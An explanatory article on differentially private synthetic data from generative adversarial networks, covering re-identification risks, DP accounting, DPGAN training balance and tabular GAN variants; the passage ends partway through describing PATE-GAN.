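# Differentially private synthetic data from generative adversarial networks, and its limits for chosen analyses

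## Synthetic records, GANs and differential privacy

Differentially private synthetic data is artificial data made for sharing. An algorithm generates it from real records, under a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any one person. Suppose outside researchers want to study which patients return to a hospital's ward after discharge, but the hospital is not allowed to share its 200,000 patient records. It could instead fit a statistical model to them, draw new records from the model and publish those. One popular model is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. How the hospital trains the model determines whether the published records protect the patients. The reliability of the researchers' results also depends a good deal on which analyses the hospital had in mind during training.

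### Why removing names fails

The older way to protect privacy is to delete the names from records and release the rest. In 2013 the State of Washington was selling such a file for $50. It covered 648,384 hospitalizations from 2011, each with 88 fields, including age in months, sex, ZIP code, hospital and diagnoses. Sweeney (2013), in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, collected newspaper stories about 81 people hospitalized in the state in 2011, mostly after road accidents or assaults, and looked for each person in the file. Thirty-five of them (43 percent) matched exactly one record. A reporter checked matches by contacting the patients.

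Washington could have released less detail. The federal health privacy rule, HIPAA, did not bind the state's collection, but its "Safe Harbor" provision would have required cutting dates to the year and ZIP codes to three digits. Coarser fields only help, however, if an attacker has few of them. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated from a statistical model that 15 demographic attributes would correctly single out 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset.

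Free text is harder to attack, though not safe. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (*Paradox of De-identification*, 2026) stripped the protected identifiers from 222,949 clinical notes from a New York hospital, then trained a language model to guess six patient attributes, such as sex, borough and type of insurance, from what remained. They then looked up the guessed combination in a patient database. At best this found the right person 0.34 percent of the time, against 0.0091 percent for the best baseline. The success rate is low, and the attack assumes that the adversary already has the complete patient database. But some of the leak came from medical content that a hospital cannot remove and still have notes worth sharing. The diagnosis alone predicted a patient's borough better than chance.

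### Artificial records can still be copies

Synthetic data can reveal real records, even though no row is supposed to belong to a real person. In an extreme case from *What is Synthetic Data?* (Ullman, 2022), a very flexible model fits $n$ real records by giving each one probability $1/n$, and $n$ "synthetic" records are then drawn from it. The probability that a given patient's record is never drawn is $(1-1/n)^n$, which is close to 37 percent when $n$ is large, so about 63 percent of patients' records appear word for word in the published file.

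Real generators do not fail so completely, but some memorise. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) measured this in *SoK* on 1,000 rows of Adult, a standard table of US census data. Their attackers knew everything in a person's record except whether income was high or low, which they guessed using the synthetic file. Random guessing scores 50. If attackers score higher on people in the training data than on similar people outside it, the generator has retained information about individuals. For a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into records step by step, the scores were 86.4 for people in the training data and 72.9 for people outside it, a gap of 13.5 points. For CTGAN, a GAN built for tables, they were 51.2 and 50.7, a gap the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

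This is only weak evidence in favour of GANs. CTGAN's records barely helped in guessing anyone's income, so the network had apparently learned little about how income relates to the other columns, which left it little to leak. The gap is also an average, and as Golob and colleagues point out, an average can hide a few people whose records were memorised. Work on medical images ranks the two families in the same order. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) compared them on brain scans and chest X-rays and found that diffusion models trained on few images were likely to memorise them. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), larger training sets lowered the share of memorised images. None of these results provides a privacy guarantee that a hospital could offer its patients.

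### How a GAN works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. A *generator* network turns random numbers into artificial records. A *discriminator* network receives a mixture of real and artificial records and estimates, for each, the probability that it is real. They compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police: competition improves both, until nobody can tell the forgeries from the genuine notes. In symbols, the two networks play the game

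$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Here $x$ is a real record (for the hospital, one patient's row) drawn from the distribution $p_{\text{data}}$. The generator turns $z$, a vector of random numbers drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$, into an artificial record $G(z)$. $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The first term is high when the discriminator scores real records near 1, and the second is high when it scores artificial records near 0. Training therefore adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it.

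The discriminator and generator take turns. In each round the program draws a small batch of real records and a batch of artificial ones, and moves the discriminator's parameters a step up the gradient of $V$. Then it draws fresh random numbers and moves the generator's parameters a step down. (Early in training, when the discriminator rejects every artificial record, the second term of $V$ is nearly flat, and the generator learns faster by maximising $\log D(G(z))$ instead.) The generator's step uses no real records. All its information about the patients comes through the discriminator, so privacy methods for GANs can concentrate on the discriminator.

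For a fixed generator whose records follow the distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. With that discriminator, $V$ equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$, a measure of distance between distributions that is zero only when they coincide. Ideally, then, the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs $1/2$ for every record. The objective does not single out any statistic, so a hospital cannot use it to prioritize accurate readmission rates.

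The proof also requires networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Neither condition holds in practice, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the convergence results do not apply when training adjusts the parameters of neural networks instead of the distributions themselves. The best-known failure in practice is *mode collapse*, in which the generator turns many different values of $z$ into the same record, or into a few kinds of record, so the output loses variety. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned of it for generators that train too long without an update to the discriminator. According to *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images*, it affects minority classes most. The problem persists in later GANs for tables. *Membership Inference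 over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) lists it among the open problems of CTAB-GAN+, a table GAN with privacy guarantees. In synthetic hospital data, patients with rare diseases may be missing even though the table as a whole looks plausible.

### Differential privacy

Inspecting a finished file for copies will not settle whether it is safe, because nobody can foresee what an attacker knows. Differential privacy (DP) restricts the procedure that makes the file. Let $M$ be a randomised algorithm, here the whole process from patient records to published data. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of private synthetic data, give the usual definition: $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

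$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

*Neighbouring datasets* are identical except for one person's contribution. Suppose that without Mrs Jones's record, the hospital would publish a file with some tell-tale feature 1 percent of the time. At epsilon 1 and a negligible delta, her record can raise that chance to at most 2.7 percent, since $e^1 \approx 2.7$. At epsilon 0.1, the limit is 1.1 percent. At epsilon 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the inequality by itself guarantees her almost no protection.

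Delta allows a small probability that the guarantee fails. It has to be very small, because an algorithm that published each patient's complete record with probability delta would satisfy the definition even when epsilon is zero. With 200,000 patients and a delta of 1 in 200,000, such an algorithm would expose one person on average. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore advise a delta below one over the size of the dataset.

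The inequality holds for every pair of neighbours, so it holds even against an attacker who knows every other record in the file. DP limits the extra risk a person runs by being included, but it does not prevent anyone from learning facts about people in general. If the data show that older heart patients often return to hospital, a reader can apply this to Mrs Jones whether or not the hospital used her record.

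The most direct test of that risk is a *membership inference attack*, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data. The attacker already knows what the record contains, but learning that it was included can still do harm. For example, membership in a file of cancer patients reveals a diagnosis.

The guarantee depends on what counts as one contribution, the *privacy unit*. For tables it is usually a row, which assumes that each person has only one. Hospital files often break this assumption. If the file has a row for every admission, a guarantee of epsilon 1 per row weakens to roughly epsilon 5 for a patient with five admissions. The patients who return most often, whom the researchers want to study, therefore get the least protection. The hospital can merge each patient's admissions into one row, or cap the number of rows per patient and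 divide epsilon by that cap. The guarantee also depends on how neighbouring datasets differ. Some work adds or removes one record, and some replaces one record with another. At the same epsilon, the guarantee under replacement is about twice as strong, so epsilon values under the two definitions are not directly comparable. The examples below add or remove one patient.

Two properties make the definition workable. The first is *composition*, which means that the total privacy loss from several releases can be calculated. Under the simplest rule, epsilons and deltas add, so a hundred releases at epsilon 0.1 each, with delta zero, have a combined epsilon of at most 10. The advanced composition theorem lowers this to about 6.3 in exchange for a delta of one in a million. Losses do not add when the releases are about separate groups of patients, so a table about the men and another about the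 women together have only the larger of the two epsilons. The total loss a data holder is willing to allow is the *privacy budget*.

The other property is *post-processing*, which means that computing anything from a private output causes no further privacy loss, as long as the real data isn't used again. Once the hospital has trained a generator under DP, it can draw any number of records from it and give them to anyone under the same guarantee. A single private dataset can therefore be used in any number of studies, but DP does not guarantee that their results will be accurate.

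### Target analyses, workloads and marginals

Accuracy needs a vocabulary too, and a small example will supply it. Here are eight invented patients, one row each.

| Age group | Sex | Diagnosis | Readmitted within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 40 | F | asthma | no |
| under 40 | M | asthma | no |
| 40–64 | F | diabetes | no |
| 40–64 | M | diabetes | yes |
| 40–64 | M | heart failure | no |
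| 65 and over | F | heart failure | yes |
| 65 and over | F | diabetes | no |
| 65 and over | M | heart failure | yes |

A *target analysis* is a statistic, test or prediction task that somebody names before building the synthetic data. "What share of heart-failure patients came back within 30 days?" is one, and the answer here is two out of three. A *marginal* is a table of counts over a few of the columns. The marginal for age group and diagnosis has nine cells:

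| | Asthma | Diabetes | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 40–64 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 65 and over | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The *workload* is the list of statistics that the synthetic data should reproduce accurately. It might be this one marginal or all six two-column marginals of the four columns. It can differ from the statistics that an algorithm measures on the real data to build the synthetic data, and Ponomareva and colleagues carefully distinguish the two.

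In *SoK*, another survey of the field, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) call marginals over few columns "the go-to choice of statistics for tabular data". These marginals capture much of the structure of real tables, and one person has little influence on them. They are also small. A table of 20 columns with three possible values each has about 3.5 billion combinations of values, nearly all of them empty in any hospital's data, while its 190 two-column marginals have 1,710 cells in total.

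### Gaussian noise and the budget measure rho

To release a marginal under DP, one adds noise to it. The *Gaussian mechanism* draws the noise from a bell curve whose width depends on the statistic's *sensitivity* $\Delta$, the furthest that one person's presence can move the answer (as a straight-line distance, if the answer is a list of numbers). It publishes

$$f(D) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 \Delta^2 I),$$

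where $f(D)$ is the true answer, $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier and $I$ indicates that every number in the list gets its own independent noise. One more patient adds 1 to a single cell of a marginal, so the sensitivity is 1 however many cells there are. For epsilon below 1, a multiplier of $\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ is enough. With epsilon 0.5 and a delta of one in a million, this comes to about 10.6.

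Each count in the table is then typically off by about ten. The noise is the same size for every group, so in a hospital with 200,000 patients it barely changes a cell of 9,000, but it is nearly as large as a cell of 12 and would hide the count of the eight patients above. DP therefore distorts statistics most for rare patients, whom mode collapse already tends to drop. DP-SGD, the standard way to train a GAN privately, applies the same mechanism to a neural network's gradients at every training step.

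Training takes thousands of such steps, and a careful table release may involve dozens of marginals. Adding up epsilons then badly overstates the privacy loss, so researchers often use *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, which Bun and Steinke defined in 2016. It measures privacy loss by a single number, rho ($\rho$). An algorithm satisfies it if, for all neighbouring datasets and every $\alpha > 1$, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ between the two output distributions (a measure of how far apart they are) is at most $\rho\alpha$. This definition is convenient because a Gaussian release with multiplier $\sigma$ has a $\rho$ of exactly $1/(2\sigma^2)$, and the rhos of successive releases add. AIM, a leading generator for tables, keeps a running total of rho. It adds $1/(2\sigma^2)$ for every marginal it measures, plus an amount for choosing which marginal to measure, and stops when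 the total reaches its limit.

A total of $\rho$ implies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP with $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$, for any choice of $\delta$. Releasing each of the six two-column marginals of the patient table with $\sigma = 10$ gives a $\rho$ of 0.005 per marginal and 0.03 in total, which implies an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.3 at a $\delta$ of one in a million. Converting each release separately and adding the epsilons would give about 3.2 for the same noise and data.

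### Fidelity and utility

Synthetic data can be judged by its fidelity and its utility. *Fidelity* is the degree to which it resembles the original data, for instance in its marginals. *Utility* is whether a given analysis of it gives the right result. Hu and colleagues tie utility to the analysis, so for someone counting patients it may be the error in the counts, and for someone training a classifier it is the classifier's accuracy.

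Fidelity and usefulness for a given analysis can diverge even in a table of eight rows. If we leave the first three columns of the patient table unchanged and move the three "yes" entries in the last column to the two asthma patients and the man with diabetes, every column keeps the right counts, so a column-by-column fidelity check would find no errors. But the readmission rate for heart failure drops from two in three to zero. Conversely, a file with a nonsensical sex column may still answer the heart-failure question perfectly. Ponomareva and colleagues report the same problem for images, where synthetic pictures can score well on visual quality and still be poor training data for a classifier. They recommend that users test private synthetic data on their intended use.

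Fidelity is also not a measure of how private a dataset is. Golob and colleagues compared TVAE, a neural generator without privacy protection, with MST, which builds its records from noisy marginals, run at epsilon 0.1. The two matched the real marginals almost equally well, but attackers who tried to infer people's hidden attributes were 1.5 times as accurate with TVAE's records as with MST's.

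## Adding noise to the discriminator's training

One way to make a GAN private is to add noise only to the discriminator's training. Xie and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name DPGAN, and the survey *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (2025) still lists it as the most common strategy. Part of its appeal was that analysts could work "without having to pre-specify the analyses they wish to perform", as Boob, Cummings and colleagues wrote in *Private Synthetic Data Generation via GANs* (2018). Their proposal won the Unlinkable Data Challenge of the US standards agency NIST, according to Fan's *A Survey of Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020).

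Even so, the early results were poor. In *Private GANs, Revisited*, Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023) attributed much of the problem to how people had trained these networks, and produced far better data with the same privacy budget. Their main test case was MNIST, a public set of 60,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The privacy unit was a single image.

### The training loop

Bie and colleagues' version of DPGAN goes as follows.

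1. Draw a batch of real images. Include each of the $n$ images independently with probability $q = B/n$, where $B$ is the intended batch size. With $B = 128$ and $n = 60{,}000$, $q$ is about 0.0021.
2. Have the generator make $B$ artificial images.
3. For each image separately, compute the gradient $v$ of the discriminator's loss, which is $-\log D(x)$ for a real image and $-\log(1-D(x))$ for an artificial one. If $v$ is longer than a fixed clipping norm $C$, shrink it to length $C$. In symbols, $\text{clip}(v) = v \cdot \min(1, C/\lVert v\rVert)$.
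4. Add up the clipped gradients, add a random vector drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2I)$, and divide by $2B$.
5. Update the discriminator's parameters with this noisy average.
6. After every $n_D$ discriminator steps, update the generator once, using new artificial images and an ordinary gradient with no clipping or noise.

Training stops after $T$ discriminator steps. A program called a *privacy accountant* then computes epsilon from $T$, $\sigma$, $q$ and the chosen delta.

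Without the artificial images, steps 1 to 5 are *DP-SGD* (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the general method that Abadi and colleagues published in 2016 for training neural networks privately. Adding one real image to the batch adds a vector of length at most $C$ to the sum, so the sum has sensitivity $C$ and step 4 is the Gaussian mechanism. Clipping is essential because without it a single unusual record could change the sum by more than any fixed amount of noise would hide. However, clipping shortens the longest gradients the most, and these are likely to come from the records least like the rest.

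As Fan describes the original DPGAN, Xie and colleagues kept each discriminator weight within a small range and proved that this bounds the gradients, instead of clipping the gradients explicitly. Later variants clip the gradients directly and adjust $C$. A smaller $C$ requires less noise but discards more of the gradient. Because gradients tend to shrink during training, one group lowered $C$ exponentially with each generator update.

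Computing a separate gradient for every image is slow. *Differentially Private Synthetic Mixed-Type Data Generation For Unsupervised Learning* (Tantipongpipat, Waites and colleagues, 2020) describes a shortcut in which the program instead clips the average gradient of a small group of records. This is much faster but less accurate, because the same amount of noise is added to a sum with fewer terms.

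### Why the generator needs no noise

The generator's update in step 6 depends on the real images only through the discriminator's parameters, which are already the output of a differentially private procedure. The update is therefore post-processing, and the number of generator updates does not affect epsilon.

The guarantee covers the discriminator as well, so a hospital could publish both networks. *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (2025) instead adds noise to the generator's gradients and trains the discriminator without noise for stability, so the discriminator has to stay secret.

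The post-processing argument requires that real data affect the generator only through the discriminator. This condition is easy to meet with MNIST, but GANs for tables often use the real data in several other places.

### How the accountant arrives at epsilon

For their basic MNIST experiment, Bie and colleagues set both the clipping norm and the noise level $\sigma$ to 1. At a delta of 1 in 100,000, this allowed 450,000 discriminator steps for an epsilon of 10. That epsilon looks impossibly low at first. A single Gaussian release with $\sigma = 1$ has a rho of 0.5, and an average image is in 960 of the 450,000 batches. Even if we count only those batches, rho is 480 and epsilon is more than 600.

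Random sampling is what makes the difference. At any given step an image has only about a 0.2 percent chance of being in the batch, and an attacker who sees the noisy gradient doesn't know whether it was. This greatly reduces the privacy loss, an effect known as *amplification by subsampling*. In the method that Mironov, Talwar and Zhang published in 2019, which Bie and colleagues used, the Rényi divergence of one step, for a whole-number order $\alpha$, is

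$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_{k=0}^{\alpha}\binom{\alpha}{k}(1-q)^{\alpha-k}q^{k}e^{k(k-1)/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

If every image were in every batch ($q = 1$), this would reduce to $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$, the usual value for the Gaussian mechanism. At order $\alpha = 3$, that is 1.5 per step. With $q = 128/60{,}000$, it is about 0.0000118, less than a hundred-thousandth as much. The divergences add across steps, so 450,000 steps come to about 5.3. The simplest conversion to epsilon adds $\ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$, here 5.8, and gives an epsilon of 11.1. A sharper conversion and a search over other $\alpha$ lower it to about 10.

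The calculation is valid only if the program makes an independent draw for each record at each step, as Tantipongpipat and colleagues point out. Ordinary training code instead shuffles the data once and works through it batch by batch, which gives a different privacy loss.

Epsilon is an upper bound, and better accounting can lower it without any change to the data. Ponomareva and colleagues trace accounting methods from Abadi's *moments accountant* through Rényi differential privacy to numerical accountants that track the whole distribution of the privacy loss and often give the tightest known bounds. With a newer numerical accountant, Bie and colleagues' epsilon of 10 becomes 9.32 for the same training run. The reduction can be larger. According to Fan, the developers of a GAN for the SPRINT blood-pressure trial reported that Rényi accounting would have cut their stated privacy budget to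 about a quarter. Epsilons published in different years are therefore hard to compare.

An ε of 10 is still not a strong guarantee. The work on trajectories uses it as a default because it is the largest value that people still regard as realistic in deep learning and smaller values greatly reduce utility.

### Noise five times as long as the gradient

The discriminator in this experiment has 1.72 million parameters, so the noise vector has 1.72 million coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Its length is close to $\sqrt{1{,}720{,}000}$, or about 1,311. The signal is the sum of about 256 clipped gradients, half from real images and half from artificial ones. Each gradient has a length of at most 1, so their sum has a length of at most about 256, which it reaches only if they all point in the same direction. The noise is therefore at least five times as long as the summed gradient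 at every step.

The discriminator can still learn, because the noise is spread over 1.72 million directions and its typical size along the true gradient is only 1. The noise is also independent from step to step, so it partly cancels. If the gradient kept pointing the same way for $k$ steps, the signal would grow in proportion to $k$ and the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. After 50 steps, the signal could have a length of 12,800, against about 9,270 for the noise. This is a best case, since real gradients are shorter and change direction, but it suggests that a noisy discriminator needs many steps against the same generator before its outputs are useful.

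Early private GANs did not give the discriminator those steps. Bie and colleagues note that Xie's group took five discriminator steps per generator step, as in the non-private GAN they had adapted, and that others took one.

### A discriminator no better than chance

To find out what went wrong, Bie and colleagues measured the discriminator's accuracy just before each generator update. In ordinary training with one discriminator step per generator step, accuracy settled at around 60 percent. In private training it immediately fell to 50 percent, no better than chance, and never recovered. DP had weakened the discriminator so much that it could not tell real digits from artificial ones, while the generator kept taking full, noiseless steps based on the discriminator's output.

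The remedy was to let the discriminator take more steps between generator updates. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because epsilon depends on the total number of noisy steps and not on when the generator is updated. However, the generator gets fewer updates. With 50 discriminator steps per generator update, 450,000 discriminator steps allow only 9,000 generator updates.

They measured the quality of the images by the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). To compute it, one runs real and generated images through Inception, a network already trained to classify photographs, and records the values of one of its inner layers. FID treats each set of values as a bell-shaped cloud with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measures the distance between the clouds:

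$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower scores are better. Real MNIST images score 1.0 against the test set, and the same GAN trained without privacy scores 3.4.

| Discriminator steps per generator update | Generator updates | FID at epsilon 10 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
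| 1 | 450,000 | 205.3 | 11 h 3 min |
| 10 | 45,000 | 103.4 | 6 h 33 min |
| 50 | 9,000 | 18.5 | 5 h 56 min |
| 100 | 4,500 | 21.0 | 5 h 57 min |
| 200 | 2,250 | 26.6 | 5 h 54 min |

FID measures fidelity. To measure utility, Bie and colleagues trained an image classifier on 60,000 labeled generated digits and tested it on real ones. Increasing the number of discriminator steps per generator step from 1 to 50 raised the classifier's accuracy from 40.3 to 93.0 percent. Accuracy was 97.0 percent when the classifier was trained on the non-private GAN's images and 99.2 percent when it was trained on real images. Beyond 50 steps the results got worse, because the generator received too few updates to finish learning.

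A larger privacy budget makes a noisy count more accurate, but it can make a private GAN's images worse if the discriminator takes too few steps per generator update. At 10 steps per update, the images were best after 50,000 discriminator steps, when the run had used an epsilon of about 2.85. By 150,000 steps, the generator had collapsed on several digits and was producing slight variations of the same 6 and the same 7.

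An alternative to the balance explanation is that the discriminator just needed less noise. Bie and colleagues kept one discriminator step per generator update and tried a range of lower noise levels, using fewer steps to keep epsilon at 10. The best result was an FID of 127.1 and an accuracy of 57.5 percent. At the lowest noise level, the privacy budget allowed only 360 steps. Raising the discriminator's learning rate by a factor of 5, 10 or 50 did not fix the images either.

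A restart experiment supports their account more directly. They trained a GAN without privacy, saved it at three points, and resumed training from each under different settings. With few discriminator steps per generator update, adding noise made the generator worse than it had been at the restart. With 50 steps, the discriminator's accuracy followed that of non-private training and the generator kept improving. When there was no noise to compensate for, taking ten steps per update instead of one worsened the GAN's FID from 3.4 to 8.3.

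### Larger batches and a moving schedule

If the trouble is a weak discriminator, anything that strengthens it within the privacy budget should help, such as a larger batch. Bie and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 2,048 and the noise level from 1 to 5.6, which left enough budget for 98,000 steps. The summed gradient can then have a length of up to about 4,096, compared with about 7,300 for the noise. The noise is still longer, but by a factor of less than two instead of five. With 20 discriminator steps per generator update, FID fell to 13.2 and accuracy rose to 94.0 percent. Non-private training gained almost nothing from the larger batch.

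The other option is to vary the number of steps. Early in training, the generator's digits are so crude that even a weak discriminator can spot them, so 50 steps per update would be wasteful. Bie and colleagues started at one step and increased the number (to 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on) whenever the discriminator's recent accuracy fell below a threshold of 60 or 70 percent. They measured this accuracy only on artificial images, because using real ones would have consumed some of the privacy budget. The adaptive schedule, with batches of 512, gave an FID of 12.8 and an accuracy of 95.1 percent.

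These are large gains over earlier private GANs. At epsilon 10, the best published figures for schemes that use the votes of many discriminators or add noise to the generator's gradients were an FID of 61.3 and an accuracy of 80.9 percent. A private diffusion model did better still.

Results were worse at the stricter budget of epsilon 1, where the adaptive schedule reached an FID of 52.6 and an accuracy of 81.3 percent. Larger batches alone did not clearly help at that budget. Average accuracy fell from 76.9 to 67.5 percent, and FID varied greatly from run to run. Harder images also remained a problem. On small colour photographs of celebrities' faces at epsilon 10, a classifier trained on the generated images recognised gender in 82.4 percent of real photographs, compared with 96.6 percent for one trained on real data, and the FID was 170.8.

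### Records with labels

The first DPGAN made images without labels, so they could not be used to train a digit classifier. In *DP-CGAN*, Torkzadehmahani, Kairouz and Paten (2020) used a *conditional* GAN, in which both networks receive the label $y$ as an extra input. The discriminator judges whether $x$ is a plausible image for the label $y$, and the generator makes an image for whichever label the user requests.

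DP-CGAN also clips the gradients of the losses on real and artificial images separately, then adds them. Earlier methods clipped the gradient of the combined loss, so a large gradient from an artificial image could make clipping shrink the real image's contribution. Bie and colleagues also clip the two separately, though they note that privacy does not require clipping the gradients from artificial images, since only the real images need protection.

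Torkzadehmahani and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled synthetic MNIST images generated with an epsilon below 10. They scored the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The score was 87.57 percent, against 92.17 percent for classifiers trained on the real data. They used one discriminator step per generator step, so the method could probably have scored higher.

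### Tables with mixed columns

A hospital's table is in some respects harder to imitate than a set of digits. It mixes categories with numbers, the numbers may have several peaks, and some diagnoses are rare. CTGAN, the non-private table GAN that leaked so little in Golob and colleagues' test, handles these difficulties with three techniques, which *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* (2023) lists. It rescales each number relative to the nearest peak in its column (*mode-specific normalisation*). Its *conditional generator* can produce rows in a chosen category. Its *training-by-sampling* draws rows so that rare and common categories appear more evenly. In *DP-CTGAN*, Fang, Dhami and Kersting (2022) combined CTGAN with differential privacy for medical data and reported better results than earlier models at the same privacy budget on several benchmark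 datasets.

Each of these devices can let information from the real data reach the generator by another path. For example, DP-CGANS, a model from *Improving Correlation Capture in Generating Imbalanced Data using Differentially Private Conditional GANs* (2022), is designed to preserve relationships between columns. It picks two categorical columns at random, say sex and diabetes, and computes from the real table how often each combination occurs. It then chooses a combination, giving rare ones a higher chance than their frequency in the table, and trains both networks on it. The method adds noise to the discriminator's gradients but not to these frequencies or to the peaks it finds in the numerical columns, so its epsilon doesn't account for everything the model learned from the patients' data.

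Training-by-sampling raises a second problem. The accountant's formula assumes that every row enters a batch with the same probability $q$. If the program draws rows with a rare diagnosis more often, those patients take part in more steps than the formula allows for, and they lose more privacy than stated. A hospital can solve the first problem by adding noise to the frequencies and counting that measurement against the privacy budget, and the second by running the accountant with the highest sampling probability of any row. Readers of a published epsilon have to check that both were done.

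Tantipongpipat and colleagues handled mixed columns differently. A GAN usually represents a category by a row of zeros with a single 1, so a column with 500 diagnosis codes becomes 500 columns. Their DP-auto-GAN first trains an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a record into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. The generator then only has to produce plausible short lists, which the reconstructing half of the autoencoder turns into full records. The autoencoder and the GAN both learn from real data with DP-SGD, each with its own noise level, and the accountant adds up their privacy losses. On MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records, and on the census table Adult, they reported good results at an epsilon of about 1, where earlier work had needed about 200. An epsilon of 200 gives practically no protection, so the size of the improvement partly reflects how weak the earlier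 guarantee was.

Other methods change the loss function. *DTGAN* (2021) uses a Wasserstein loss, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another, with a penalty that controls the discriminator's slope. In tests on three datasets, training DTGAN with DP-SGD worked better than the main alternative, which relies on the votes of several discriminators. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025), the same type of loss makes private training more stable in CTAB-GAN+.

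It is less clear how much Bie and colleagues' remedy helps with tables, because they tested only images. They speculated that their techniques might also improve private GANs for tables, where other methods performed better. Some table GANs now take several discriminator steps per generator step. DP-CGANS takes five, and *PrAda-GAN* (2025) cites Bie and colleagues to justify taking more than one.

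### Why batch normalisation has to go

Many image GANs use *batch normalisation*, which rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread over the current batch. It usually makes training faster and steadier, but a discriminator trained with DP-SGD cannot use it, because it makes the output for each image depend on the others in the batch. If Mrs Jones's record joins a batch, it shifts the mean and so changes the gradient of every other record. Clipping still limits each gradient to length $C$, but her record can change all of them, so the sensitivity of their sum is no longer $C$ and the noise is too small to hide whether her record was used.

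Bie and colleagues removed batch normalisation from both networks. Only the discriminator requires this, because the generator's batches contain no real records. DP-CGANS keeps batch normalisation in the generator.

### Tuning spends the budget too

Bie and colleagues chose 50 steps per update by trial, and that choice made the difference between a working GAN and a useless one. For each batch size, they searched over three noise levels and up to nine step frequencies, for a maximum of 27 combinations. MNIST is public, so the search did no harm. But every trial run reads the real data, and a hospital that made 27 runs at epsilon 10 and published the best would have a total epsilon of 270 under the simplest composition rule. Better accounting lowers the total, and private methods for choosing among several runs can reduce the privacy loss, but the search still adds to it. Scoring each run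 adds more if it involves comparing the output with real patients' data.

Published results rarely account for the privacy loss from tuning. Fan found it unclear whether the early private GANs had all done so, and Bie and colleagues say that they, like their predecessors, report results for their best settings without counting the privacy loss from the search. They add that a setting that depends heavily on the dataset can make a method perform worse in a real deployment once that loss is counted.

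That concern was one reason for the adaptive schedule, which replaces the search over step frequencies with a choice between two accuracy floors. Another option is to tune on public data and then train once on the private records. Bie and colleagues ran a small test of this approach with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. With a fixed schedule, the best number of discriminator steps was about 100, compared with 50 for MNIST, so the MNIST value would not have transferred exactly. With the adaptive schedule, they reused their MNIST settings, and a classifier trained on the private GAN's images reached 74.7 percent accuracy, compared with 79.5 percent for the GAN without privacy.

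## Teacher votes and noise on the generator's gradients

Bie and colleagues had to work around a discriminator weakened by noise. Two other families of private GAN avoid this problem by training discriminators on the real records without noise and adding noise to what the discriminators pass on. In the first family, many discriminators vote on whether an artificial record looks real, and noise is added to the votes. In the second, a discriminator sends the generator a noisy gradient. Bie and colleagues' tuned DPGAN has since outperformed both on images, but the designs still differ in which networks a hospital may publish and in how well they protect patients with several records.

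### How the teachers vote

Papernot and colleagues introduced the voting method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), in 2017 for training classifiers. It needed public records for the voters to label. *PATE-GAN* (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) replaced those records with the generator's own output. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) sets out the algorithm.

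1. Split the real records into $k$ parts that do not overlap, and assign a discriminator, called a *teacher*, to each part.
2. Train every teacher for five steps to tell the records in its own part from artificial ones, with no clipping and no noise.
3. Generate 64 new records and have every teacher vote "real" or "fake" on each. Add random noise to the two counts, and label the record by whichever noisy count is larger.
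4. Train one more discriminator, the *student*, on these artificial records and their noisy labels. Do steps 3 and 4 five times.
5. Update the generator once, using the student as its discriminator. Return to step 2 until the privacy budget runs out.

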